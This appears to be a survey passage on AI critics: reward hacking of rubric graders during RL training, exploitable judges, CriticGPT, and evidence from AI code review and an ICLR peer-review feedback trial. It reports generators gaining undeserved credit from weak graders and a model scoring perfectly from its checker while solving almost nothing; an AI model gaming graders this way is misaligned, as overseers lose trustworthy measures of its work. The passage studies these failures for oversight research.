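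Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect with graders that check an answer against a list of criteria. These graders don't write free-form critiques, but they fail in a similar way when they accept an answer that doesn't meet a criterion. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers but had no influence on training.

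Every 25 training steps, the team calculated what share of the criteria that the grader had just begun to count as met were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end the panel considered most of the generator's new credit undeserved. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend.

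An outside benchmark, HealthBench, confirmed that the medical answers got worse. With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, it was still rising at the end. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept going up, so they didn't show the decline.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that were not in the answer, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. A second grader of the same kind might therefore share the first one's weaknesses.

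A better grader also can't enforce a criterion that isn't on the list. Judges without the list still preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger grader. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. A critic that looks only for missing content would create the same incentive.

A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared two judges that give rewards in mathematics and found that generators exploited the more accurate one more often, and only on hard problems. In one of Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a generator earned perfect scores from the model checking its work but solved almost none of the test problems. This continued until the team added rules about the format of solutions.

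One countermeasure is to keep training the critic on the generator's latest outputs, as DeepSeek did for mathematical proofs. *RLAC* (2025) trains the critic and the generator against each other. The critic names the requirement that an answer is most likely to violate, and an outside validator checks whether the answer violates it. Both models train on the result, so the critic learns to look for the generator's current weaknesses. Training then depends on the validator's accuracy, because both models will learn from any answers it wrongly accepts.

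### Comparing the final models

McAleese and colleagues described the most direct test of whether critiques improve the supervised model. It would run RLHF twice, once with contractors who rate code unaided and once with contractors who see critiques, and then compare the code that the two resulting models write. The team considered this too expensive for CriticGPT and instead assumed that the model would improve if contractors detected bugs better.

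None of the later experiments described above makes this comparison. Cen and colleagues come closest because they compare final models, but people wrote the critiques in their study, whereas CriticGPT wrote critiques to help people rate. The weak-critic study trains on a model's critiques but has no human evaluators.

McAleese and colleagues say their assumption might fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. Suppose unaided contractors overlook half of all security holes, more or less at random. Programs with holes will still get lower ratings on average, so the reward model can learn to penalize them. Now suppose contractors with a critic find 90% of all bugs but always overlook one kind of hole, because the critic never mentions it and they have stopped looking for themselves. Their ratings are more accurate overall but don't penalize that kind of hole,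 so RLHF doesn't train the generator to avoid it.

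## What has happened where critics review real work?

Code review is the largest case. Programmers usually submit a change to a shared codebase as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and reject. An AI reviewer posts its critiques there too. In October 2025, the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, according to Trębacz and colleagues. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that a similar service has completed more than 60 million reviews.

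Real pull requests don't come with a list of their flaws, so companies judge these reviewers mostly by how programmers respond to their comments. Those responses are only loosely related to precision and recall.

### What OpenAI changed for everyday use

CriticGPT reviewed short programs that it could read in full. A pull request changes a small part of a much larger program, and most earlier tools showed the model only the changed lines, perhaps with some surrounding code. If a change makes a function return nothing instead of an empty list, whether this breaks anything depends on code elsewhere that calls the function. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines has to guess, while one with the whole repository can look up those calls and run the code.

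Trębacz and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a code reviewer. When it saw only the changed lines, it made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also see the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results again.

In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge Codex's comments on code they didn't maintain. She had several times dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour of investigating that Codex was right.

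The team favored precision over recall because programmers abandon noisy tools. According to OpenAI, engineers at Datadog, a software monitoring company, often ignored an earlier tool because its suggestions were too shallow or noisy.

The critic that OpenAI uses in training can be more sensitive than the reviewer that programmers use, and can draw on extra information about the task, such as the exact requirements. The reviewer has to infer what programmers wanted from incomplete specifications and local conventions. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one critic for both jobs. A generator trained hard against that critic might learn to write overcautious or stylized code that scores well but frustrates users.

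### When Codex reviews code written by Codex

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's own work.

The comparison can't show that, because it covers only the flaws that the reviewer reported. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook a bug both times, and such a bug would affect neither percentage. The gap between 46% and 53% could arise because the comments on Codex's code are less accurate, or because people are less willing to rework code they didn't write.

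The team also tested how recall depends on compute. They collected flaws that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then varied how much GPT-5.1-Codex could reason while looking for them. The reviewer found a large share of the serious flaws even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. This fits the idea that finding a flaw takes less work than writing correct code, since a reviewer can test a few specific suspicions while the author has to get everything right.

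However, recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex and fell faster there when the team cut the budget. Companies that generate a lot of code have the strongest reason to save on review but would lose the most recall by doing so. The test also probably overstates recall on both kinds of code, because it contains only flaws that an earlier model had already found.

### Inferring hits and misses from what developers do

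Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, compare reviewers from many companies using public activity on GitHub. Their system works in four steps:

1. It collects merged pull requests that an AI tool has reviewed.
2. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, lists the tool's suggestions.
3. The model lists the issues that developers dealt with after the review.
4. It matches the two lists. A suggestion without a matching action counts as a false alarm, and an action without a matching suggestion counts as a miss.

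From these counts, the benchmark calculates precision and recall for each pull request and averages them.

More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the AI review. The team excluded these because inactivity could mean either that the comments were useless or that nobody read them. They also excluded pull requests opened by bots, so the results provide little evidence about code that agents submit under their own accounts. The table shows the averages for early 2026 and how they change when the benchmark counts only pull requests that people other than the author also commented on.

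| Human reviewers required | Precision | Recall | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.596 | 0.415 | 88,194 |
| At least one | 0.587 | 0.403 | 20,969 |
| At least two | 0.551 | 0.373 | 3,931 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tools do worse on pull requests with several reviewers because these tend to be larger and more complex. Scores do fall steeply with size, mainly because recall collapses on very large changes. Scores may also be lower because extra reviewers find flaws that the tools missed. If so, recall looks better on the other pull requests partly because fewer reviewers were checking for flaws.

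The tools balance precision and recall differently. Codex had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.34, the second-lowest recall of 11 tools, as expected given OpenAI's preference for precision. CodeRabbit, a competing reviewer, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.50.

The team had experts assess 150 comments, without seeing how developers had responded, to check whether developers' actions reflect the quality of the comments. The experts judged that 60.7% identified a real issue. This is close to the average precision, but the comments they judged correct may not be the ones developers acted on. Across 11 tools, the experts' ratings and the benchmark's precision had a rank correlation of 0.69, so the benchmark is a reasonable guide to which tools are more precise.

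Its recall is harder to interpret. The rankings by F1, which combines precision and recall, did not correlate with those from a separate test on 50 pull requests with expert-labeled flaws. The benchmark is also not fully independent of the industry, since most of the team works for Martian, which maintains it, and two members work for companies whose tools it ranks.

### What an accepted comment shows

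Several studies report how often programmers accept AI comments, but they define acceptance differently. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often somebody marked the discussion of a comment as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) looked only at comments that proposed replacement code and checked whether the merged program had moved closer to that proposal.

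| Study | What counts as acceptance | Comments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marks the discussion as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A developer later deals with the same issue | 59.6% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code in response | 52.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code moves closer to the proposed code | 16.6% |

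The studies also cover different tools and projects, so the definitions don't explain all of the variation. Still, a company could choose a measure that makes its reviewer look good. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists other outcomes that studies have treated as signs of usefulness, including how quickly issues close and whether human reviewers forward a comment to the author.

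A rejected comment may still be correct. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI proposals that programmers had discussed but not adopted. The proposal was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the programmer had fixed the code differently, so the critique may well have been right even though its solution wasn't used. Cynthia and colleagues found that in 114 of 470 unresolved discussions, the developer had accepted the comment but never marked it as resolved.

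Programmers adopted 56.5% of the code that human reviewers proposed, compared with 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers proposed. Human reviewers know the project better, but programmers may also feel more obliged to satisfy a colleague, whose approval they may need, than a bot they can ignore.

An accepted comment can also be wrong or trivial. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, the best predictor of a comment being resolved was whether it included code the developer could apply directly. Convenience therefore seems to affect acceptance, whatever the quality of the critique. At OpenAI, code authors often use Codex to make the change its reviewer asked for. If they don't check the comment first, the acceptance rate partly measures Codex's consistency with its own reviews.

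Even when the flaw is real, a change to the flagged line doesn't prove that the flaw is fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The developer adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still lets zero through. A later revision fixes this, and another brings the error back. In artificial revision histories, a rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in nearly three quarters of the cases where the problem remained. Alenezi built these histories to include partial and temporary repairs, so the rate in real projects could be much lower.

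A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a critic's findings are correct. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. With the system in use, the share of the company's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That low rate is a good sign, but engineers who skip a false comment may not bother to mark it.

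### Flaws that leave no trace

Neither acceptance rates nor CodeReviewBench can count flaws that nobody noticed. To measure these misses, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, took bugs that developers of open-source Python projects had fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI tools review that pull request. A language model first removed bugs that a reviewer couldn't have inferred from the code.

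On 174 pull requests, the best of nine systems found about a third of the known bugs. GPT-5.2, one of the two best, found 46% of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. In CodeReviewBench, Google's Gemini reviewer had a recall of 0.44. The pull requests and perhaps the versions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what each benchmark counts. CodeReviewBench counts any issue a developer dealt with, including style and documentation.

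These results are probably lower than recall on bugs in general, since every bug in the test had already made it into the program despite whatever review the project had. OpenAI's newest model in the test was GPT-5.2, so current reviewers may do better. The scores also depend on language models' judgments of whether a comment identified the known bug. On a sample of 60 comments, one model's judgments matched the majority view of three developers 72% of the time.

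Companies can run a similar test on their own past code changes. According to OpenAI, Datadog reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to incidents and had Codex review them. This kind of test doesn't depend on whether programmers like the comments.

Bugs that an AI reviewer misses do more harm if people treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pull requests contain a serious bug, and human reviewers catch half of them, so 50 get through. If an AI reviewer independently catches a third and people keep reading as carefully as before, only about 33 get through. If people read only the pull requests that the AI has commented on, about 67 get through, which is worse than having no AI reviewer.

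Trębacz said that some people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer in this way. The company tracks how many problems still get through, and Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix. This is better evidence than acceptance because it concerns the finished code. But the comparison is between different periods, with no control group, and the programmers and their tools also changed.

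Many code changes already get little human review. In 84% of the merged pull requests in CodeReviewBench's full collection, nobody but the author commented after the AI review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, although maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders sponsored by CodeRabbit, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026).

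### A randomized trial on peer reviews

None of these code-review figures comes from a randomized comparison. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* reports the best trial of AI critiques in everyday use, which covered scientific peer review at ICLR 2025. The trial randomly divided the submitted papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would receive AI feedback. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and reviewers were free to ignore it.

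To produce the feedback, two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet independently commented on the review, and a third merged their comments. A fourth, the critic, corrected errors in the feedback and removed nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the result. Automatic tests then checked that the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the system started again. After a second failure it sent nothing, which happened for 829 reviews. Another 2,692 reviews needed no feedback.

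Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison overstates the effect a little because the first figure excludes reviews that the team selected for feedback but that received none. Even if nobody revised those, the difference would still be 13 points. The table shows other effects of being selected for feedback.

| | Control group | Selected for feedback |
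|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's response | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. The other effects are small but clear. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, but these pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the feedback. Overall, reviewers adopted 17.7% of the suggestions.

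People wrote the reviews in the trial, though some probably had help from a language model, so it didn't test oversight of AI. Most of the feedback was about making the reviewers' comments more specific. It rarely pointed out that they had misunderstood the paper, because the system raised such errors only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. A reviewer could follow all of this advice and still be wrong about the paper. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit, based on surveys of and interviews with ICLR reviewers. Reviewers welcomed help with clarity but doubted that the feedback added much of substance, and they resisted suggestions that challenged their judgment of the paper.
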